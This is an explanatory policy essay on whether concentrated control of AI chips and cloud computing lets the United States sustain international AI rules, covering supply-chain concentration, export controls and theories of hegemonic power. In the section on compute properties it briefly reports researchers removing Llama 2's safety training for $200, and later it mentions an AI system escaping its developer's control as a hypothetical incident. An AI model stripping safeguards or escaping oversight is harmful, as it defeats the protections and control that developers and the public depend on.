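# Whether concentrated control of AI chips or cloud computing can sustain durable international rules

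## What would it take for control of AI computing to sustain international rules?

AI chips are processors designed for the parallel arithmetic that modern artificial intelligence requires. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres to build and run frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Few firms make the chips, and few run data centres large enough for this work. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Since 2022 the US government has used its position to decide which countries may buy the best chips. Some researchers want it to use that position to establish common rules on frontier AI that many states would keep for a long time. Others expect that the attempt would mostly lead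 those states to buy elsewhere.

### Why frontier training takes so many chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training uses data to adjust these weights repeatedly so that the model's predictions improve, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the total for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The calculation assumes that an H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, performs 990 trillion operations a second and that a training run achieves about 30 percent of that speed. At that rate, a single chip would need more than 2,000 years. Twenty-five thousand chips would need about a month and, at the paper's assumed rental price of $5.60 per chip per hour, would cost about $100 million.

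The computing power used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, Sastry and colleagues report, while the amount a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could require millions of chips by 2030 if the trend holds.

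During training, all these chips have to work as one machine. They constantly exchange results, so developers pack them close together, link them with high-speed networks and give them dedicated power and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Researchers are looking for ways to spread one training run over distant sites, which would make frontier training much harder to detect and control. Running a single copy of a finished model (inference) takes perhaps a few dozen chips, though a service with millions of users needs thousands.

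A developer can own this hardware or rent it. Meta, Google and Amazon own theirs. Most other developers rent from a cloud provider, sending their programs over a network to the provider's chips and paying for the time. Outside China, three "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the cloud business.

A company that sells a chip has leverage to enforce a rule only until delivery, after which it can threaten only to withhold the next one. A company that rents out chips keeps its leverage for as long as the customer is using them, because it can end access at any time. Export law, however, was developed for physical goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers chip controls, used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts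 Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore try to rent time on them from data centres in third countries.

### Four properties of compute

A 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes gives the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware. AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and nobody can withdraw them once they are published. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and the paper lists four properties that make them useful for governance.

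Compute is detectable because a large AI data centre can cover several football fields and use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes, and its owner needs permits and a power connection. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellites can find most buildings of this size, but they cannot show what the computers inside are doing, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers. A determined state could also hide an AI data centre. CSIS suggests that China might place AI clusters at aluminium smelters, where the power consumption would look normal.

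Computing power is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip working for one user is also unavailable to the next. But anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy and run them. Control of chips can therefore keep others from making a frontier model, but it does very little to keep them from using one whose weights have leaked or whose developer has published them. Sastry and colleagues mention a case in which researchers used $200 and one processor to undo the safety training of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had made public.

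Compute is also quantifiable. A regulator can count chips, look up their speed and write a threshold into law. But the threshold measures how much computation a system took, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system for predicting the structure of proteins, outperformed humans at its task with fewer than 10²³ operations, a hundredth or less of what GPT-4 took. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any given ability each year.

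Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can build. This concentration gives governments a chokepoint, a step that others cannot quickly replace. Sastry and colleagues warn that using it gives a country that loses access a stronger reason to build its own supply chain.

These properties will probably weaken at different rates. Suppose that by 2040 half the world's frontier models run on Chinese chips. Inspectors could find and count those chips as easily as American ones, and their owners could still lock other users out, but the US government would no longer decide who owned them. An agreement that relies on the American power to refuse supply could not survive that change, but one that relies on inspection, such as the international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss,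 could continue if China joined it.

### Who may have computing power, and what they may do with it

People in this debate often conflate access rules, which govern who may obtain chips or computing power, with conduct rules, which govern how developers build, test, secure or release frontier models.

Export controls are access rules. They require a company to get a licence, which is government permission for a particular transaction, before it sends listed goods, software or technology abroad. In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to rented computing. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold equals roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced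 SI chips*. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, which include finding out who owns its customers. The control depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing, regardless of how well the customer tests its AI for safety.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, included a conduct rule requiring American companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. The government used the amount of compute to identify which models deserved attention. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

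An embargo on chips can work perfectly and still leave every frontier developer free to test its models as little as it likes, so controlling access does not by itself govern conduct. A government can try to influence conduct by making access conditional, for example by letting a country buy chips only if its laboratories test their models in an agreed way.

### Two accounts of what a dominant supplier can do

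In the hopeful account, a supplier nobody can replace can set conditions, check compliance and punish violations, and those conditions then become common standards. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) gives the most detailed version. Member states would regulate frontier development at home to a shared safety standard. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits with the others, for instance through subsidised use of models or reserved computing capacity. Together, members would deny non-members chips, cloud computing and dangerous models except on terms the members set. A member that broke the safety rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. This threat is somewhat credible because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, according to O'Keefe. Benefit-sharing matters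 just as much to the scheme, because it gives poorer states a reason to stay when no one is threatening them.

In a looser version, the United States would bargain country by country. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) lists terms Washington might seek in return for chips, including reports of AI incidents, protection of model weights against theft and know-your-customer checks in new data centres. G42, the leading technology company of the United Arab Emirates, reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment while it was seeking American components for a partnership with Microsoft. This is decent evidence that a supplier can extract concessions, but much weaker evidence that it can establish common standards, since the deal involved one buyer and the best-known terms were about China.

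On the opposing account, the supplier weakens its power by using it. One industry source told Winter-Levy that quotas for each country would amount to a "trustometer", a public measure of how far Washington trusts each government. Emirati sources said that Beijing had pointed to the licensing delays over G42 as proof that the Americans were arrogant and unreliable. Saudi Arabia, which faced limits on its purchases of advanced chips, expanded its joint ventures with Chinese technology companies and put $400 million into the Chinese AI start-up Zhipu. Dropping a restriction does not necessarily restore confidence. The United States imposed caps on chip exports to most of the world in January 2025 and later withdrew them, but the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) observed that the episode had already shown other governments that Washington was willing and able to control their access to compute.

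This causal claim is hard to establish. Saudi investors may have wanted a share of Zhipu anyway, and some analysts point out that China was working towards chip independence long before the 2022 controls. It seems safer to say that restrictions add to a motive many states already have.

Both camps accept that the United States can impose some terms today, and few people in either expect its position to last forever. Even *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which wants democracies to press their advantage, describes it as a narrow window. Much of the dispute is about whether countries will get into the habit of following shared rules before they can buy a good enough substitute for American chips. It also matters how burdensome the conditions are. A government might go on reporting serious AI incidents long after it could buy chips elsewhere, because reporting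 takes little effort and it learns from other countries' reports, but it would have much less reason to go on avoiding Huawei.

### Four tests of a durable rule

A durable rule should survive a change of government in the supplier state. The January 2025 caps in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule did not survive one. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how the Trump administration abandoned the caps in May 2025, around when they were due to take effect, and formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

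Most of the states and companies that are supposed to apply a rule should also comply without repeated threats. Malaysia or the Netherlands, for example, should be willing to keep applying it if Washington stopped pressing. This standard does not cover the target of an embargo, which will naturally try to get round it. Resentment among the states applying the rule is a bad sign. When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, one of its stated reasons was diplomatic tension with partners the rule had placed in a second tier, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

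The third test is whether the rule would survive once other suppliers appear. Winter-Levy calls American dominance in chips "a contingent feature of the current economic moment", and a rule that depends only on that dominance will last only as long as the dominance does.

The fourth is whether the rule binds the supplier. The leading frontier developers that O'Keefe lists are all American, so a rule on dangerous training runs that exempted American companies would be unfair and would also miss most of the runs that matter. O'Keefe wants procedures to restrain the most powerful members of his scheme, but he concedes that states may find it harder to regulate their own government AI projects than to regulate private firms.

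A rule can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. The US ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China has lasted, in changing forms, under presidents of both parties, probably in part because it does not limit what American laboratories may train. Executive Order 14110, which did bind American developers, lasted less than fifteen months. Other countries have more reason to accept a rule that also imposes burdens on the supplier at home, but those burdens give the supplier's next government more reason to repeal it.

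Willing compliance is also hard to recognise while a monopoly lasts, because a state that agrees with the rules behaves just like one that follows them only because it has nowhere else to buy chips. The two begin to act differently only when another supplier makes them an offer. Ten years of compliance would therefore appear to meet the second test but provide little evidence about the third.

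## How concentrated is the supply of AI computing, and who controls it?

No country can yet make a frontier AI chip on its own. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has no factories. It relies on manufacturing in Taiwan, machines from the Netherlands, memory mostly from South Korean companies, and some raw materials from China. The US government can stop Nvidia from selling chips, but it cannot easily make a Taiwanese company produce them. Its control over the world's AI computing depends on which steps American companies dominate and how far American law applies to the others.

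### From raw materials to the data centre

An AI chip starts as silicon, which smelters extract from quartz. The industry also needs small quantities of metals such as gallium. China produces most of the world's silicon metal and almost all of its gallium, though neither is scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the whole supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) points out that Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina, the raw material for aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium in it.

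Three companies supply most of the specialised software that engineers use to lay out a chip's circuits. Nvidia is by far the largest seller of AI chips. Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips but also design their own, which Google calls TPUs and Amazon calls Trainium and Inferentia.

How dominant Nvidia is depends on what one counts. Akimitsu, using analysts' estimates, gives a single firm 86 percent of the market for AI chips. But *Who owns the world’s compute?*, by the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google holds around 25 percent of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that TPUs provide around three quarters of Google's share. Google's TPUs alone would then make up about 19 percent of the total, leaving at most 81 percent for Nvidia and everyone else. The 86 percent figure probably counts only chips that companies sell to others. Google has begun selling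 TPUs to others too. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) mentions sales of TPU systems to other data-centre operators as one source of Google's cloud growth.

Nvidia sends its finished chip designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which uses lithography machines to print the circuits onto silicon wafers with patterned light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced fabrication at 92 percent, but that figure comes from 2021 research. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, gives a newer comparison, but only with China. It puts TSMC's capacity for chips finer than 7 nanometres at more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity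 of Huawei and its Chinese manufacturing partner SMIC.

An AI processor needs data very quickly, so it sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply HBM at scale. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) see no current alternative to TSMC at comparable scale or quality. Most of the finished chips go to a handful of American companies.

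| Step | Leading supplier or owner | Share | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | China | 99% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Design software | Three companies | 74% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Chipmaking equipment | Five companies | 70% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | July 2026 | Akimitsu |
| AI chips | Nvidia | 86% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Most advanced fabrication | Taiwan | 92% | 2021 research | Akimitsu |
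| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung | About 85% | August 2026 | Goujon and colleagues |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud services of all kinds | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 61% | Third quarter of 2026 | TelecomTV |

### One index for the whole chain

Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, puts these steps on a common scale, using data as of July 2026. The scale is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which American competition authorities use to judge mergers. The calculation squares each supplier's percentage share and adds the results. In high-bandwidth memory, shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent give

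57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174,

which is Akimitsu's figure for that market. (Goujon and colleagues give Micron only 15 percent, so the exact shares are uncertain.) A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which for memory is about 2.4. The American authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Where a source lumps small suppliers together, Akimitsu leaves their squares out, so the scores are minimums.

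Market concentration scores are about 1,150 for the use of frontier models and 1,410 for cloud services. Further upstream, closer to the raw materials, design software scores 2,030, memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100, gallium 9,804 and EUV lithography 10,000. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated part of the supply chain. Competition authorities could do little about the upstream monopolies, because most are in foreign countries or under state control.

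The rise is less regular than this suggests. EUV machines score higher than any mineral, and copper mining, at 1,206, is about as spread out as the use of frontier models. More importantly, the index measures concentration among companies in the cloud and memory markets but among countries in the mineral markets.

The cloud market is far more concentrated when shares are counted by country instead of by company. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* gives third-quarter 2026 shares for seven American companies (Amazon 26 percent, Microsoft 19, Google 16, Oracle 4, SpaceX 3, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2 each) and for China's Alibaba (4 percent). These shares produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,340 by company and at least 5,200 by country. Akimitsu finds a similar gap for developers of frontier models, who score around 500 by company but 5,539 by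 nationality in 2026, though the latter figure rests on only 23 models. The count by country matters more for judging which governments can set terms, and by that count the cloud market is highly concentrated too.

A high score also does not show how a supplier could use its position. According to Akimitsu, that depends on the input's share of a product's cost. If an input makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only 0.1 percent. Gallium's share is negligible, so China gains little leverage by raising its price but a great deal by refusing to sell it, as it did to the United States in 2024.

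### How the layers divide between countries

In Rhodium's report, Goujon and colleagues use market shares to score the United States, China and a group of American partners from 0 to 4 on their hold over each layer. The partners are the other G7 members, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
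| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

Cloud infrastructure is one of the least concentrated layers in Akimitsu's analysis and the strongest American layer in Rhodium's. Both can be true because several companies compete in the cloud market and most of the large ones are American. In semiconductors, the American score is barely higher than the Chinese one. This is somewhat misleading because the score averages equipment, materials and fabrication but omits chip design, where Nvidia's position would raise the American result considerably. However, Nvidia's designs are of little use without a factory, and the partners have most of the strength in making chips.

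Rhodium often treats the United States and its partners as one bloc, which it describes as dominant in semiconductors, though it acknowledges that they do not all take the same approach to China. The bloc can use its combined position only when the relevant governments agree, or when one of them can compel the others.

### Who owns the finished chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It converts different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 and relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, according to its *AI Chip Owners*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced only 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a particular company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller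 known companies and unknown owners.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power from the hyperscalers, Epoch AI found. Google divides its chips between its own AI laboratory, its other businesses and its cloud customers. Epoch AI also thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading frontier laboratories. A 71 percent share of the chips therefore does not mean a 71 percent share of frontier development.

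Cloud revenue data are more recent but less precise, because AI-specific services make up only about a third of the revenue. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put Amazon's share at 29 percent, Microsoft's at 20 and Google's at 13 in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, Amazon and Microsoft had fallen to 26 and 19 percent, while Google had risen to 16. If the index is calculated from just these three shares, as Akimitsu did for 2025, it falls from 1,410 to 1,293. Haranas reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time, so some AI developers are now also selling computing services.

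### Is there a single dominant supplier?

ASML has a monopoly in EUV lithography, and TSMC in packaging and Nvidia in chip design come close to having one. No country dominates the whole chain. The United States comes closest if we count only the design and ownership of AI chips, but it would get few new chips if Taiwan stopped making them.

A frontier AI chip needs lithography, fabrication and memory, so the loss of any one of them could hold up production. A government that controls one of these chokepoints can therefore refuse chips to somebody fairly easily, but guaranteeing chips is much harder because it needs the agreement of the other countries that hold chokepoints. The benefit-sharing that O'Keefe proposes would require both American approval and continued production by Taiwanese and South Korean companies.

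Many chipmaking tools, by contrast, have rival makers in different countries. If the United States bans Applied Materials from selling a machine to a Chinese factory, the factory may be able to buy a similar one from Tokyo Electron in Japan. The ban then works only if every government with a capable supplier joins in.

Dependence is also mutual, since the EU is home to ASML but relies heavily on American cloud companies. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes reliance on foreign cloud and AI providers as one of two problems that prompted the European Commission to propose a law in June.

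### How American law reaches foreign factories

American export controls can also cover a foreign product that contains more than a set share of American parts. The foreign direct product rule can apply even to a product with no American parts, if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment to make it and the product is going to a destination or customer that the rule specifies.

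If a Taiwanese factory uses American machines to make a processor for Huawei, the US foreign direct product rule may require it to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before shipping the processor to China, even though the processor never enters the United States. A company that ignores the requirement risks penalties and the loss of American tools that it cannot easily replace. The United States first applied the rule to Huawei in 2020 and has since extended it to chipmaking equipment, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X. American strength in equipment and software thus gives Washington some legal power over chip production and shipments in other countries.

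American legal reach has limits, and the United States has needed Dutch consent to keep ASML's EUV machines from China. During Trump's first term, ASML was due to send one to a Chinese customer. According to the newsletter, the machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised it with the Dutch prime minister. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed and the machine never shipped. The newsletter opposes new legislation and has an interest in showing that persuasion works, but the Dutch have certainly kept EUV machines from China. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* dates that ban to 2019 and says the Netherlands extended its restrictions in 2023 to ASML's best DUV machines.

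Japan aligned its controls in the same year, requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July 2023 without naming China as the target. The United States had begun to require licences for two older ASML models, and in September 2024 the Dutch government expanded its own controls and took over that licensing. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan. An ally that adopted similar controls could therefore keep making its own licensing decisions.

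South Korea has had less freedom to decide for itself. Goujon and colleagues note that American controls ban sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, even though two of the three makers are Korean. Since 2020, Chinese AI chip designers have also progressively lost access to foreign factories, most importantly TSMC's. All four governments hold chokepoints, but the Netherlands seems to have bargained most successfully over how to use them.

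### A deadline for the allies

Many members of Congress think the allied controls still leave too many gaps. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give allies a deadline to close them. The Senate version allows 150 days and one extension of up to 90 days, while the House version allows 240 days. If an ally had not adopted comparable restrictions by then, the Commerce Department would have to impose them on the ally's companies. In the Senate version, officials would first have to find that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would harm American security.

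The bill would cover every DUV immersion machine, the type that chipmakers use for the most demanding work they do without EUV. It would also apply to machines that Chinese factories already own. Repairs and software updates at designated factories would need licences, which the government would normally refuse (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The House text expressly prevents officials from using its waiver to accept allied rules that are weaker in practice.

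Supporters want to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to the defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that pressure for tighter controls grew in November after Nvidia's chief executive admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. In early December Congress had still not decided whether to include the MATCH Act.

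The Dutch government is lobbying against the bill. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said so during a visit to Beijing on November 25, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The EU has also objected. The Dutch have an obvious commercial motive, since China provided 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. ASML's chief financial officer argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. This argument serves the company's interests, but it may well be right.

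The Dutch have therefore agreed to restrict EUV and the better DUV machines, but not everything that Congress wants to restrict. If BIS compelled ASML to comply, the gap might close sooner, but those restrictions would probably end when BIS withdrew them, whereas the Netherlands could maintain its own controls even if a later American president lost interest.

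## Why might a dominant supplier produce stable rules, or fail to?

The Dutch have cooperated with American controls on ASML up to a point and resisted beyond it, as weaker states often do with a powerful one. Political scientists and economists have several theories about where that point lies. They developed most of these theories to explain trade, money and war, and some of the assumptions fit AI computing badly.

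### Reasons to expect stability

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger concluded that the slump that began in 1929 lasted so long because no country was both willing and able to steady the world economy. Britain no longer had the means, and the United States did not take over. Steadying the economy would have required a country to keep its market open to goods that nobody else was buying, continue lending abroad and provide emergency cash during bank panics. These measures are expensive, and they help even countries that contribute nothing. A small country therefore has little reason to pay for them, but a very large economy may gain enough from stability to pay alone. Other scholars developed this argument into hegemonic stability theory, the theory that an open world economy depends on one dominant state, or hegemon.

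Economists call something a public good if its provider cannot keep anyone from benefiting from it. AI chips are not a public good, but safe frontier development is much closer to being one. If every laboratory took care not to release a model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon, all countries would be safer, including those that had signed no agreement. A chip supplier could therefore offer access to its chips in return for contributions to safe development. But Kindleberger's leader also contributes more than its share, which for frontier AI would mean limiting its own laboratories, and export controls do not do that. By Kindleberger's reasoning, American dominance would produce conduct rules only if the US government cared enough about safety to accept such limits.

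A leader does not have to be generous, though. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) recalls the political scientist Stephen Krasner's argument that a hegemon can make possible an agreement that leaves every member better off, and still choose the version it prefers. It can push the terms in its favour only until another state would do better by staying out. The *Comment* describes the Western order that the United States built after 1945 as one that served central American interests and was almost certainly an improvement for its members. An AI agreement could likewise favour the United States heavily, for instance by adopting a testing standard that American laboratories already meet, and still be worth joining.

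John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why a leading state might limit its own power. A country that has just won a major war can do almost anything it likes, so weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. If it accepts institutions that restrict it and give the others a say, they have less reason to resist. Those institutions may also go on protecting its interests after its advantage has shrunk. Ikenberry thinks democracies can limit themselves more convincingly, since foreigners can watch their decisions and lobby the people who make them.

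The timing of this argument suits AI computing quite well, because if the American lead is going to shrink, the best time to set the rules is now. But the winners Ikenberry describes knew they had won. An American government that expects its lead in AI to grow may prefer to wait, and one that fears losing the race may not want to bind itself at all. Democratic openness also has a drawback. It lets foreign governments lobby Congress and the White House, but it also lets them see that the next president may cancel whatever this one promises, as happened with the chip caps of January 2025.

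In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber argued that states sometimes willingly join an arrangement that leaves them worse off than before it existed. If a powerful group can go ahead without them, they can't return to the old situation, and joining may be better than staying out. He argued, for example, that Mexico sought a trade agreement with the United States partly because an earlier US-Canada deal threatened to draw trade and investment away from it.

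The countries that hold the chip chokepoints have this kind of power over most others. Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan agreed to sell only to countries that followed a common testing standard. A country that had been buying chips without conditions might dislike the change and join anyway. O'Keefe's proposed scheme works partly this way. However, Gruber's argument holds only if outsiders have no better option. China is large enough to stay out, and it could sell its own chips to other countries that wanted to do the same. Members that had joined only because exclusion was worse would be among the first to switch to Chinese chips.

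### How dependence becomes power

Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade makes a country richer and better able to arm itself, but also gives it power to coerce partners that cannot withstand an interruption. He had in mind Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe. Dependence is usually unequal. The same flow of goods might make up 40 percent of a small country's trade and 2 percent of a large one's, so only the small country is vulnerable to a threat to stop it.

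Hirschman also noticed that trade creates groups inside the weaker country who profit from it and want good relations with the stronger one. This probably applies to AI computing. A government that has helped build a data-centre industry around Nvidia chips will face objections from that industry whenever it considers defying Washington. Dependence can therefore produce compliance for a long time without threats. It is much less clear that these companies would defend a rule on model testing, which does nothing for their business, as strongly as they would defend their supply of chips.

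Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) shifted attention from trade between pairs of countries to the shape of whole networks. Money, goods and information tend to flow through a few hubs that have far more connections than the rest. A state can use a hub as what Farrell and Newman call a panopticon, to collect information about everyone who passes through, or as a chokepoint, to cut somebody off. To do either, a state that hosts a hub also needs legal authority over the companies that run it and domestic institutions that can make them obey.

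Farrell and Newman illustrate this with two networks. Banks send each other payment instructions through an international messaging system, which the United States and its allies can use both to monitor others and to exclude them, if they agree to do so. On the internet, the United States can obtain information from the big American companies without asking its allies, but it lacks the domestic institutions to make those companies cut off other states.

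A dominant chip supplier can effectively cut off buyers, but it cannot see what they compute with the chips it has sold them. This matters little for an embargo, but it is a serious weakness for a rule about how buyers use the chips, because the supplier has to learn about a violation before it can punish one. A cloud provider is better placed to detect violations because it runs the machines.

In the older liberal view, hubs are less of a concern. Farrell and Newman cite Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who accepted that the United States looked like a hub but argued that a network has several possible hubs, and that the imbalances shrink as others fill the gaps. Farrell and Newman believe the imbalances last. For AI chips, the disagreement is mostly about how quickly the imbalance will shrink. A new supplier of lithography machines would fill a gap as Keohane and Nye expected, but an agreement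 made before then would have to work with the existing imbalance.

A dominant supplier can also depend on the countries it supplies. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 essay by Farrell and Newman, describes the United States learning what it is like to be the target of economic coercion. It cites the "framework deal" that Washington announced with China that June, after China had restricted exports of rare-earth materials that American manufacturers needed. If the United States threatens China's access to computing, it has to consider what China might withhold in return. The threat is safer against a country that controls nothing Americans need, so a rule enforced by threats would bind small states much more tightly than China.

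In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) applies political scientist Susan Strange's distinction between the power to make a state do something and structural power, the ability to set the framework in which it has to choose. Ereli believes that compute now gives its owners structural power, and warns that a country which aligns itself with one supplier to secure access becomes more dependent on that supplier. The paper is commentary rather than a test of the theory, and it goes too far in calling compute the basis of all other kinds of power. The warning is reasonable, though, because a country that relies on promised American chips has less reason to pay for alternatives and will have fewer options if the promise fails.

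### Could rules outlast the supplier's dominance?

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argues that rules can survive the decline of the dominant state that created them. States with shared interests often fail to cooperate because they do not know what the others are doing and find it hard to negotiate every issue from scratch. An international institution reduces both problems. Once it exists, members may keep it going because it is useful and would be hard to replace, even if the dominant state can no longer force them to.

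Keohane's argument works only where the members already share some interest. Incident reporting probably meets this condition, since Washington and Beijing might both want to know about an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. An embargo on China could last at most among the suppliers, as the Dutch and Japanese licensing systems might. The argument therefore supports conduct rules over access rules, although access rules have lasted longer in American policy so far. It also requires someone to build the institution before the dominance that could help create it ends.

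Duncan Snidal attacked the theory more directly in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). He pointed out that a hegemon able to exclude others can also make them contribute, so the order it maintains may mainly benefit the hegemon. He also doubted that cooperation needs a single leader. A few large states may each gain enough to contribute, and the relative decline of the largest can encourage the others to do more, because they can no longer leave the work to it.

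AI computing seems well suited to this kind of small group, since so few states control chokepoints or train frontier models. But one member can make a small group fail. If the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all supported a rule on dangerous training runs and China did not, the leading Chinese laboratories could ignore it. American laboratories would then object to a burden that their main foreign competitors had escaped.

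### A model of coercion and escape

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model several of these arguments mathematically. Their main example is financial services such as payment systems, but they expect the reasoning to apply to other industries with economies of scale, where a product gets better or cheaper as more people use it.

The basic model has one hegemon and many identical smaller countries. A bank in a smaller country can use the hegemon's payment service, a domestic service or both. The hegemon's service improves as banks around the world adopt it, while a domestic service improves only with domestic use. Before production begins, each government sets taxes, subsidies or restrictions for its own banks, and the hegemon then gives every foreign bank a choice between meeting its demands and losing access. These demands can include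 money, political concessions and changes in what the bank buys.

Let V be a bank's profit with access to the hegemon's service, V° its profit without it, and T the payment that the hegemon demands. The bank agrees if

V − T ≥ V°.

The most the hegemon can take from the bank is V − V°, and this gap is its power over the bank. Economies of scale widen the gap. As more banks join the global service, it becomes more useful, which raises V, while the domestic service loses customers and gets worse, which lowers V°. The benefits of sharing one system therefore also make exclusion from it more damaging. This gives the hegemon a reason to subsidise its own service or ask foreign banks to make less use of their domestic ones. In the model, the hegemon makes the world rely on its system more than would be best for everyone.

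The smaller country's government anticipates that the hegemon will take the whole gap and leave the smaller country's banks with V°, however valuable access is. It therefore does best by raising V°. Any use of the hegemon's service weakens the domestic alternative by taking business away from it, so the government's best policy is to ban the hegemon's service and subsidise the domestic one. Every country does the same, and the hegemon loses all its power. All of them would have been better off if no country could coerce the others and none needed to defend itself.

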